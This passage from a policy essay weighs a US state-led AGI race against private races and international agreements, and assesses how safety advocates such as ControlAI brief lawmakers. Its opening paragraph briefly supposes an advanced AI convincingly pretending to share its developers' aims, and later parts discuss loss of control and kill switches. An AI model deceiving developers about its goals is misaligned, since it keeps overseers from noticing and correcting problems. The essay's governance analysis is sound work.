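A state project could still be more dangerous than the companies if it moved faster or kept more secrets. Barnett and Scher point out that an advanced system might convincingly pretend to share its developers' aims, so the developers would need time even to notice a problem. They argue that if problems take time both to notice and to solve, people who race will solve only the easiest ones. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder, and that the United States and China would find it harder to cooperate on safety research.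 A classified project might also exclude the outside auditors whom American companies agreed to admit in 2026.

### What a government could do that companies cannot

Supporters of a national project can argue that only the state can protect the most valuable models from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

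The risk of theft is a strong argument for government involvement, but not for a race. In Barnett and Scher's version of the private race, officials can help companies with security, or require them to improve it, without taking over. A single national site would also have drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that an enemy could more easily disable it in a single attack, and that strict surveillance of staff might drive away some of the best researchers.

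A government could also reduce the number of competitors. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to buy up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. Whether this would be legal or practical is contested. Barnett and Scher accept that a single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. It could also make a later halt easier, since there would be fewer developers to stop.

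A merger at home could still make the race more dangerous, though, if it drew China into it.

The best argument for a state project is that a government could order every American developer to stop on the same day, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose its customers and best researchers to a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and described how a project might decide whether to order a stop, but she took no position on whether the government should start a project.

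She wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders regularly, such as every quarter, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. They would also report after each large increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Company policies at the time set the threshold at a doubling for OpenAI, a fourfold increase for Anthropic and a sixfold increase for Google DeepMind.

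Urgent reports would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project could continue only if its developers argued, with evidence, that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts could refuse permission to train a new model, and Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they learn they cannot do it safely.

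This would be much stronger oversight than American companies accepted in the 2026 accord, but it would work only if officials were willing to use it. They would have started the project to beat China, and they might have to stop it while believing that China was still going. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had abandoned its bomb, and the United States kept building missiles after it learned there was no missile gap. Rendall and colleagues also note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

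Unlike a company, a government can offer to stop if China stops too, but it doesn't need to own a laboratory to make that offer.

### Who would hold the power

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, even if it avoided war and kept control of its AI. If superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would give the people who controlled it the same advantage over other Americans. Those people, who might be a company's executives, the head of the project or part of the security services, could carry out a coup much more easily than anyone can today. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to be able to refuse illegal orders, as armies can. Designers working quickly and in secret would have little chance to ask the public which orders it should refuse.

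A company that succeeds in a private race could also become too powerful to govern. But several companies with similar systems might check one another, and a single project would remove that check. According to Barnett and Scher, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar considered in 2024 whether there should be one project or many, and thought that more projects might distribute power more evenly.

Barnett and Scher are unsure whether a state-led race is worse than the alternatives. Even with many developers, they expect AI to cause massive economic inequality, and someone could still use methods such as extortion to try to seize power. They nevertheless think a national project is more likely than the private race to lead to a bad permanent order, and that seems right. Companies answer to courts and regulators they do not control. If the state itself held the most powerful AI, judges and legislators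 would have to restrain the people who commanded it, and they would have less information to do so if the project were secret.

### Whether both sides could hold back

A state race looks worst beside an agreement not to build superintelligence, so its opponents have to show that such an agreement is possible. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, is their argument that it is. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

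| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. That would make holding back the better choice in every case, which contradicts their description.)

If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

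The result depends on officials thinking that a state would gain little by winning alone. Suppose instead that they valued winning alone at 9.5 and a race between both states at 5, because they thought the danger was small and their chances were good. They would then hold back only if they were about 91% sure the other side would too. If they valued winning alone at more than 10, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if they knew the other side had stopped.

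A 2025 RAND paper models the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of going faster. Officials who take in only what a warning says about the benefits are likely to see the race this way, while those who also believe what it says about the risks may see a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state might race even if it understood the danger. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which the United States considers equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%.

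Inspections are difficult because a state that lets in enough inspectors to prove it is complying may also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to explain why arms control is rare. Agreements are easier when inspectors can tell a technology's banned uses apart from its civilian ones and when the technology is not yet part of the economy. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see.

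This part of their case has weakened since 2024. American companies now build very large data centres for commercial purposes, so a site's size is weak evidence that its owner is trying to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that spreading training over many smaller sites, or finding more efficient algorithms, would make inspections harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, an agreement might delay superintelligence by some years, leaving time for safety research, but not prevent it permanently.

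They also propose a less ambitious form of cooperation, in which the United States could publish what it learns about keeping AI under control even if it never signed a treaty. No country wants its rival to lose control of an AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

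### China's aims

If China were already racing to AGI, American restraint might let it win. Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign of such a race by October 2026, nor the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

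That agrees with what Kyle Chan told Congress and with Luong's reading of Chinese policy documents. But Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that points the other way, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

The public record is reasonably good evidence of what the Chinese government is asking its agencies and companies to do, because the government has to tell them, but it is much weaker evidence about a secret programme. A Chinese company's ambitions are also not necessarily the state's. American companies were trying to build AGI for years before any official body recommended that the government do the same.

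How China interprets American actions is harder to establish. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists value what they call "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. A strategist who thinks this way would see a successful American project as the end of China's security. Katzke and Futerman also point to American statements that could cause alarm. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

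This shows why Chinese leaders might feel threatened, but not that they do. In 2026 they took part in talks on AI, and Xi called for safeguards. A government that feared American AI but had not decided to race might do this, and so might one that wanted to gain time.

The possibility that a rival could win is only a limited argument for a state-led race. American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors, and China's quickest way to catch up would probably be to steal American models. Better security would address the threat of theft directly. A national project might also give China's government a reason to start the programme that the Americans feared.

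### Preparing without choosing

RAND researchers proposed in 2026 that the United States should avoid committing to any one strategy yet, an approach they call "Freedom of Action". Their paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, compares seven possible strategies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

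- Dominance, in which the United States leads AI development and suppresses other countries' programmes.
- Co-development of safe superintelligence by a group of countries that includes China.
- Preparedness, which relies on voluntary promises, outside evaluation, incident reports and the ability to recover from accidents.
- A moratorium above agreed limits, with checks on every country.
- Deterrence, in which the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents others from continuing, by force if necessary.
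- Continuity of society, a last resort in which scattered, self-sufficient settlements try to survive.
- Acceleration, which trusts markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe.

A Manhattan Project response is closest to a strategy of dominance. The RAND researchers think a unilateral strategy may be sensible if one country can gain a decisive advantage and the United States can keep it. They are also unsure how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. Dominance would need favourable answers to several of these questions. If nobody can gain a decisive advantage, the benefits of winning are too small to justify a race. If somebody can, Katzke and Futerman's warnings about war and the concentration of power apply in full.

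Freedom of Action would have the government spend money now on things that could be useful under several strategies, including AI safety research, ways to find out what American and foreign systems can do, technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement, and emergency plans. Clark thinks the United States is following something close to acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

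In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also reject the choice between winning the race and slowing it. They would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare the armed forces to counter rapidly changing AI weapons. An official who believed AGI was near could adopt either plan without starting a crash programme.

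But a rival might not see these plans as neutral. RAND's researchers want the United States to keep the ability to secure "geopolitical advantage" as well as ensure humanity's survival. A Chinese planner could reasonably see new military capabilities and better intelligence on Chinese laboratories as preparation for dominance. Technology for verifying an agreement would be more reassuring, especially if the United States offered to let China help design it.

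## How safety advocates have weighed whether and how to brief officials

Even if a state-led race would be worse than the alternatives, a briefing does harm only if it makes that race more likely. Whether it does depends on the fifth premise of the worry, which concerns how likely AI companies, investors and China hawks are to convince officials without the adviser's help.

### The sum behind the decision

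Let *q* be the chance that other people would convince officials that AGI is near and powerful if there were no briefing. Let *r_o* be the chance that officials race to build AGI if others convince them, and *r_b* the chance that they do so if the briefing convinces them. Suppose that the briefing always convinces them, and that unconvinced officials never race. The chance of a race is then *q* × *r_o* without the briefing and *r_b* with it, so the briefing changes the chance by *r_b* − *q* × *r_o*.

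Some invented numbers show how much depends on *q*. Suppose *r_o* is 0.5 and *r_b* is only 0.3, because officials who understand the danger are less eager to race. If *q* is 0.4, the chance of a race is 0.2 without the briefing and 0.3 with it. If *q* is 0.8, the chance is 0.4 without the briefing and still 0.3 with it. The briefing makes no difference to the chance when *q* is 0.6, which is *r_b* divided by *r_o*.

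The same calculation applies to restraint, such as a treaty or binding safety rules. Suppose the chance of restraint is 0.1 if officials hear the news from others and 0.3 if they hear it from the adviser.

| Chance that officials would have believed anyway (*q*) | Change in the chance of a race | Change in the chance of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.10 | +0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | +0.22 |

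When *q* is 0.4, the briefing makes both a race and restraint more likely, so the adviser has a hard choice. On these numbers, the briefing would be worth giving if restraint did at least two-fifths as much good as a race did harm.

A briefing can reduce the chance of a race only if the safety adviser gets the danger across better than others do, and only if that advantage lasts once officials go back to hearing from everyone else. If officials respond to the adviser exactly as they respond to a lobbyist, *r_b* equals *r_o*, and the briefing can only raise the chance of a race or leave it unchanged, however high *q* is.

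The assumption that the briefing always convinces officials matters less. If it convinces them only half the time, and they are otherwise as likely as before to hear the news elsewhere, every change in the table halves but keeps its direction.

### Who else is telling officials

Nobody has measured *q*, but there is some evidence about who else talks to officials. In July 2023 Pentagon officials gave senators their first classified briefing on AI, covering how it could preserve America's military edge and how China was using it. The senators left mostly confident in their country's position, Elkind reported for Fox News in *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of 'existential' threat*, where the "existential" threat is China.

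Pottinger (2026), deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that myths were leading policymakers towards "a losing path" in the AI competition with China. The next month OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party about what was at stake for American-led AI. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI for the America First Policy Institute, cited the letter when he testified to the same committee in April. Congress was therefore hearing about AI as a contest with China from people who were not safety advocates, though this does not show that officials believed AGI was near.

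British ministers heard mostly from industry. Two members of Torchbearer Community, lgonza and a co-author, searched government records from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters. They counted about one with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to ban superintelligence. Both writers support ControlAI, and ministers have many good reasons to meet companies. Still, the figures suggest that British ministers would probably have heard about advanced AI even if safety advocates had stayed silent.

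Ordinary legislators knew much less. In December 2024, an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of Congress did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. In April, a district office director asked for material to help explain what a data centre was.

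These offices mostly lacked knowledge of how AI works and how the law treats it, rather than awareness that AI might be powerful. Lobbyists have little reason to supply that knowledge. By Mass_Driver's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. An adviser who explained why developers might lose control of AI would therefore add something that most other visitors left out.

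Audiences differ in how much they learn from a warning and how much power they have to act on it. Those who could start a race, such as the president and his security officials, were the most likely to hear about AGI from people other than safety advocates, and by October 2026 Trump was talking about superintelligence himself. The warning was newer to backbenchers and junior congressional staff, who cannot start a national programme.

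### Staying silent

People who decide not to warn governments seldom publish their reasons, so the best record of the case for silence comes from people who regretted speaking. After the Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, members of the effective altruism movement, which has supported much AI safety work, argued online about whether they had helped cause it. One commenter, who had spent all day crying, wrote, "And we contributed to this," and added that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essays and that the groundwork had been laid before he was involved.

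Another commenter agreed that Aschenbrenner had probably influenced the Commission, but asked whether the movement had made him argue for a race. Someone replied that a good part of his influence and thinking came from the movement's ideas, and that he would probably not have written the essays without its wider community and mentors. The sceptic answered that this did not make everyone in the movement responsible, and that Aschenbrenner's mentors had presumably not wanted an arms race. The sceptic added that the atomic bomb would not have existed without the physicists of the 1930s, but that better ethical norms among them might not have prevented it.

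Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that the commissioners had relied on Aschenbrenner, and Kuiken did not credit him when explaining where the idea came from. Even if they had relied on him, they would not have misheard a warning, because he deliberately argued for an American project. In the sum above, he counts as one of the other people from whom officials hear about AGI. The exchange is better evidence that a community worried about AI can produce advocates of racing than that its briefings backfire.

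The commenters also disagreed about export controls, which many people in AI safety had supported as a way to slow China down. One thought the controls were enough to start an arms race, because they are openly hostile and push the two economies apart, leaving each side with less to lose from racing. In this commenter's view, anyone who backs the controls must find an arms race acceptable. A second commenter would not go that far, but had disliked the work on export controls from the start. After seeing others celebrate them as the movement's great policy success, this commenter became convinced that the movement's future work on AI policy would probably do net harm.

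If these critics are right, safety advocates should worry more about the policies they ask for than about what they say in briefings. But people can support export controls without wanting a race. They may believe that a larger American lead would leave time for safety or give the United States something to offer in a negotiation. The dispute is partly about how Chinese leaders respond to pressure, and neither side in the exchange had evidence on that.

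Other critics doubt that AGI is near. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 forum, participants recalled that forecasts of AGI had often been wrong. Sceptical experts expected AGI to take ten or twenty years, and some thought the idea too incoherent or too distant to deserve lawmakers' sustained attention. If they are right, a warning that AGI will arrive by 2028 could provoke an expensive and hostile race with China to build something neither country can yet make, without averting any imminent danger.

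An adviser can partly answer this objection by being honest about the uncertainty. Several participants at the forum noted that experts had repeatedly shortened their forecasts, and many argued that uncertainty made early preparation more valuable. The Federation of American Scientists reported broad support for "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful whether AGI arrived soon or late. A crash programme would not qualify, because much of its value depends on AGI being close.

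Silence also has a cost of its own, since foreign analysts may notice it, as Flyorov noticed the missing papers on fission.

### Telling legislators plainly about extinction

ControlAI's staff tell lawmakers directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask them to say so in public. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, began the briefings in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff. Of the lawmakers and teams she briefed, 42% were from the House of Commons, 35% from the House of Lords and 22% from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

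The campaigners ended each briefing by asking for support for a short statement. The statement noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It praised specialised AI for helping science and medicine, described superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw an early version told the campaigners that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

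García Martínez found that she had too little authority to be believed if she simply asserted that AI might kill everyone. Instead, she handed over the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and let the lawmaker read the names. She then explained that developers grow AI systems from data rather than writing them line by line, so even experts cannot say why a system deceives its users. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove them safe before anyone may use them.

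García Martínez estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers the briefings up to May 2025, that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. The obstacles she described came from disbelief or resignation. One staff member thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Others doubted that governments could control AI when they had failed to clean up social media. Her list of difficulties did not include lawmakers wanting Britain to build superintelligence first.

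About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met had supported the campaign by May 2025. A year later the figure was about 48.5%, not counting people who signed without a meeting. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. She recalled that the first ten were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

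MPs then called for a ban on superintelligence in December 2025, and in January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on the subject, one of them about an international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency.

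On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government told them it was not the right approach. The government also rejected a "kill switch" for AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explained that bills like this one, introduced by individual members without government support, rarely become law. MPs mostly use them to draw attention to an issue.

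Burnham has since moved towards the campaigners' concerns, though not towards their ban. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was in danger of advancing beyond human control, and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by then, possibly before he took over, but he gave other reasons for his warning. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the judgement of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and disclosed that attackers had used AI tools to disable services at a government department. He took the danger seriously and asked for international rules, which hesitant advocates doubt they can get a head of government to do. But Britain is not one of the two leading competitors, and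 its prime minister has less hope of winning a race.

### How good the campaign's record is

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest and most efficient they had found. They declared a conflict of interest because some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

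Their figures support a more modest conclusion. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, won 246 parliamentary supporters in about five and a half years, roughly half ControlAI's yearly rate. But it had only one or two people working on Parliament, against about three at ControlAI, so the two groups won similar numbers of supporters per year of staff time. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, while ControlAI won fewer than 50 in 16. ControlAI did have a harder subject, since voters and newspapers already cared about Europe and the climate, and few people had heard of superintelligence.

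The number of signatories is weak evidence about whether warnings could start a race. Lawmakers chose whether to accept a meeting and whether to sign, so those most open to the message are over-represented. A lawmaker who left the meeting convinced that Britain had to build superintelligence before its rivals would be counted only as a non-signatory. The supporters are also mostly backbench MPs, peers and members of devolved legislatures, who control neither the intelligence agencies nor the defence budget. The campaign shows that many legislators can hear a blunt warning about loss of control and ask for regulation, but it does not show how a defence minister would respond.

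### The China question

Lawmakers who accept the danger often ask what happens if China keeps developing AI. A reader of García Martínez's first account asked why it did not mention China, a familiar threat that might have caught policymakers' attention. García Martínez replied that China had come up in her meetings, and that she thought racing to build a technology nobody understands was neither desirable nor inevitable.

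In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti argued that if any country built superintelligence, every country would be in danger, including the one that built it. He concluded that an American ban would have to come with a policy, shared with allies, to "prevent and deter" its development everywhere, starting with bilateral agreements.

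This answer removes the reason to race, since no country would gain by building something that nobody can control. But it persuades only officials who already accept that control would fail. Those who think it might succeed will still want to be first. The promise to deter other countries also creates a problem. If the United States threatened China's AI projects to enforce a ban that China had not signed, Chinese leaders might interpret the threat as a bid for dominance.

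Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, accepted that great powers had a clear reason to want superintelligence for a decisive military advantage, but argued that they could lose control of their own military systems as they built AI into them. He concluded in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that no nation had an interest in that outcome. Katzke and Futerman made a similar argument about superintelligence itself.

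### Using the language of national security

Many safety advocates describe AGI as a national security issue because officials already have people and money for such issues. ControlAI's statement describes it this way. But the phrase is ambiguous, because it can suggest that AGI would strengthen the state as easily as that AGI would threaten it.

One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' forum described AGI as "millions of programmers limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute" (computing power). A defence official could take this as a reason to buy as many chips as possible. Another speaker described very advanced systems as "deception machines" that could keep governments and armies in a permanent fog of war, which makes them sound much less desirable to acquire.

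Sobel's bill goes further towards describing a threat. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). No government could want such a system, but a defence ministry confident of controlling its own AI could argue that the definition did not cover that system. Advocates would still have to persuade officials that control was likely to fail.

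Lawmakers raised concerns about both AI itself and competition with China at a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of one man fighting an army of identical agents and compared it to humanity fighting an AGI with the wrong goals. He then announced a bill that would require AI to follow human values. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, spoke about the risks of AI that automates AI research and the danger of China getting it first. *congress asks better questions* welcomed Moran's questions as progress but said there was "way too much obsession with 'beat China'".

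The setting probably encouraged this, because the committee exists to deal with China. Advocates who want a discussion of loss of control might do better before a committee on science or commerce.

### Asking for something specific

By the middle of 2025, according to *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, policymakers already knew that AI was "a big deal" and were more concerned with what America should do about it. If so, a briefing that only raises the alarm leaves officials to choose their own response. A British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to make much the same point, telling her, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, she brought up possible next steps earlier in each meeting.

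Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation, made the most detailed set of requests in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with him. The post sets out four ways the arrival of AGI might go.

- Plan A. The United States and China agree to slow down, with ways to check that neither is cheating.
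- Plan B. The US government takes charge without an agreement, builds a lead of at least a year, and then spends the lead on making AI safe. It works with willing companies and sabotages projects that will not cooperate, such as Chinese ones.
- Plan C. Companies race with little government involvement, but the leading ones care somewhat about safety and try to save time for it.
- Plan D. Companies race, and the leader does not care about safety.

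Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the best and would at least halve the chance of catastrophe compared with Plan B, but he also thinks it is the least likely. His main complaint about Plan B is that it has no good way out. The United States could try to impose its will on the world with AI it still controlled, or hand over control to systems it could not fully trust. China might see either coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production.

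Marsh nevertheless prefers Plan B to a race between companies, because he expects a company race with no oversight to end in loss of control. He therefore wants the government to take AGI seriously, even though it might respond with Plan B. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, rated the risk of loss of control equally high for a national project and a private race.

The disagreement may come from Plan B's definition, which, like Aschenbrenner's Project, relies on the government using its lead for safety. None of the four plans describes a government-led race whose leaders do not care about safety, which is the outcome hesitant advocates fear most. Marsh comes close when he discusses a US-only "Manhattan Project for AI". He is not optimistic that one would solve the control problem unless people who prioritized that problem designed and led it, and he thinks governments are usually less competent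 than companies.

Marsh asks for measures that would make an agreement easier to reach. One is a small joint committee of Congress, set up for perhaps two years, with its own expert staff and the power to summon company leaders and see secret information. He prefers Congress partly because its members hold many different views, which makes it hard for anyone to use it to seize power.

He also wants the government to build a register of powerful AI chips, their locations and their owners. American agencies could begin alone, because large data centres are easy to find, and later compare their register with a Chinese one. He wants engineers to develop equipment that would let a data centre run approved AI models but not train new ones. Companies would then have less reason to fight an agreement, because they could keep earning money from their existing models.

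Marsh is less sure about measures that would help the United States win a race. Staff at the AI Futures Project disagree about chip export controls, which might make China more willing to negotiate by weakening it, but might also make the United States less willing by strengthening its position. Better security at data centres would make it harder for China to steal models, but China would also know less about American progress. Marsh accepts that bringing more AI experts into government might do harm, because they could help the executive branch take control of the industry, but he thinks this risk is small compared with the benefit.

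These doubts are a reason for advisers to choose their requests to officials carefully. A chip register would also be useful in a treaty, while a bigger lead over China is useful mainly in a race.

Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more confident about export controls. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, he argued that stronger controls would improve America's position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he said there may also be enough votes to require companies to protect their models from theft, and that large majorities might support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and kill switches. He did not ask for a national AGI programme, but officials who want to race could adopt the export controls and theft protections for their own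 reasons and never seek the treaty.

Specific requests to Congress have had some success, but so far only in proposed bills. By early December legislators had published three serious proposals on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One would require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. None would set up a state project to build AGI. The bills followed a summer of security incidents and an election in which voters were concerned about AI, so they are not evidence that briefings alone work.

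Congress has not yet created a joint committee like the one Marsh wanted. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the Senate, a supporter of a joint committee lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

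Legislators have also taken up ControlAI's request. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ControlAI advised on the bill, according to Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop work on advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that people who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Senate and House versions both went to committee, and Mynet did not expect the bill to pass.

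### Briefing several governments at once

A government that accepts the danger may still race if it thinks its rivals have not. ControlAI tries to address this by giving the same warning in several countries. Andrea Miotti (2026) reported in March that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in total. One employee in Canada went on to meet about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian parliament held a series of hearings at which Miotti, Tegmark and Aguirre testified. Another employee works in Germany. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices by May, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee.

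Miotti wants enough countries to treat superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war. They could then pass national bans and enforce an international one through inspections and sanctions, as governments do with nuclear weapons. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* set a goal of working in every G7 country.

The approach suits the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, in which states hold back if they expect others to. A Canadian minister who knows that German and British lawmakers have heard the same warning has more reason to think an agreement is possible. Briefing middle powers is also less risky, because few of them could build AGI before the United States or China even if they wanted to. They could still press both countries to negotiate, as Burnham intends to do at the G20.

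ControlAI's method depends on independent legislators who will meet a campaigner, and China has no equivalent of the British backbencher. China is also outside the G7, and its leaders could see a ban agreed among America's allies as another attempt to hold their country back. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' forum saw other routes in signs of concern about advanced AI among China's policy elite and in high-level talks between Chinese officials and prominent American scientists and policymakers.
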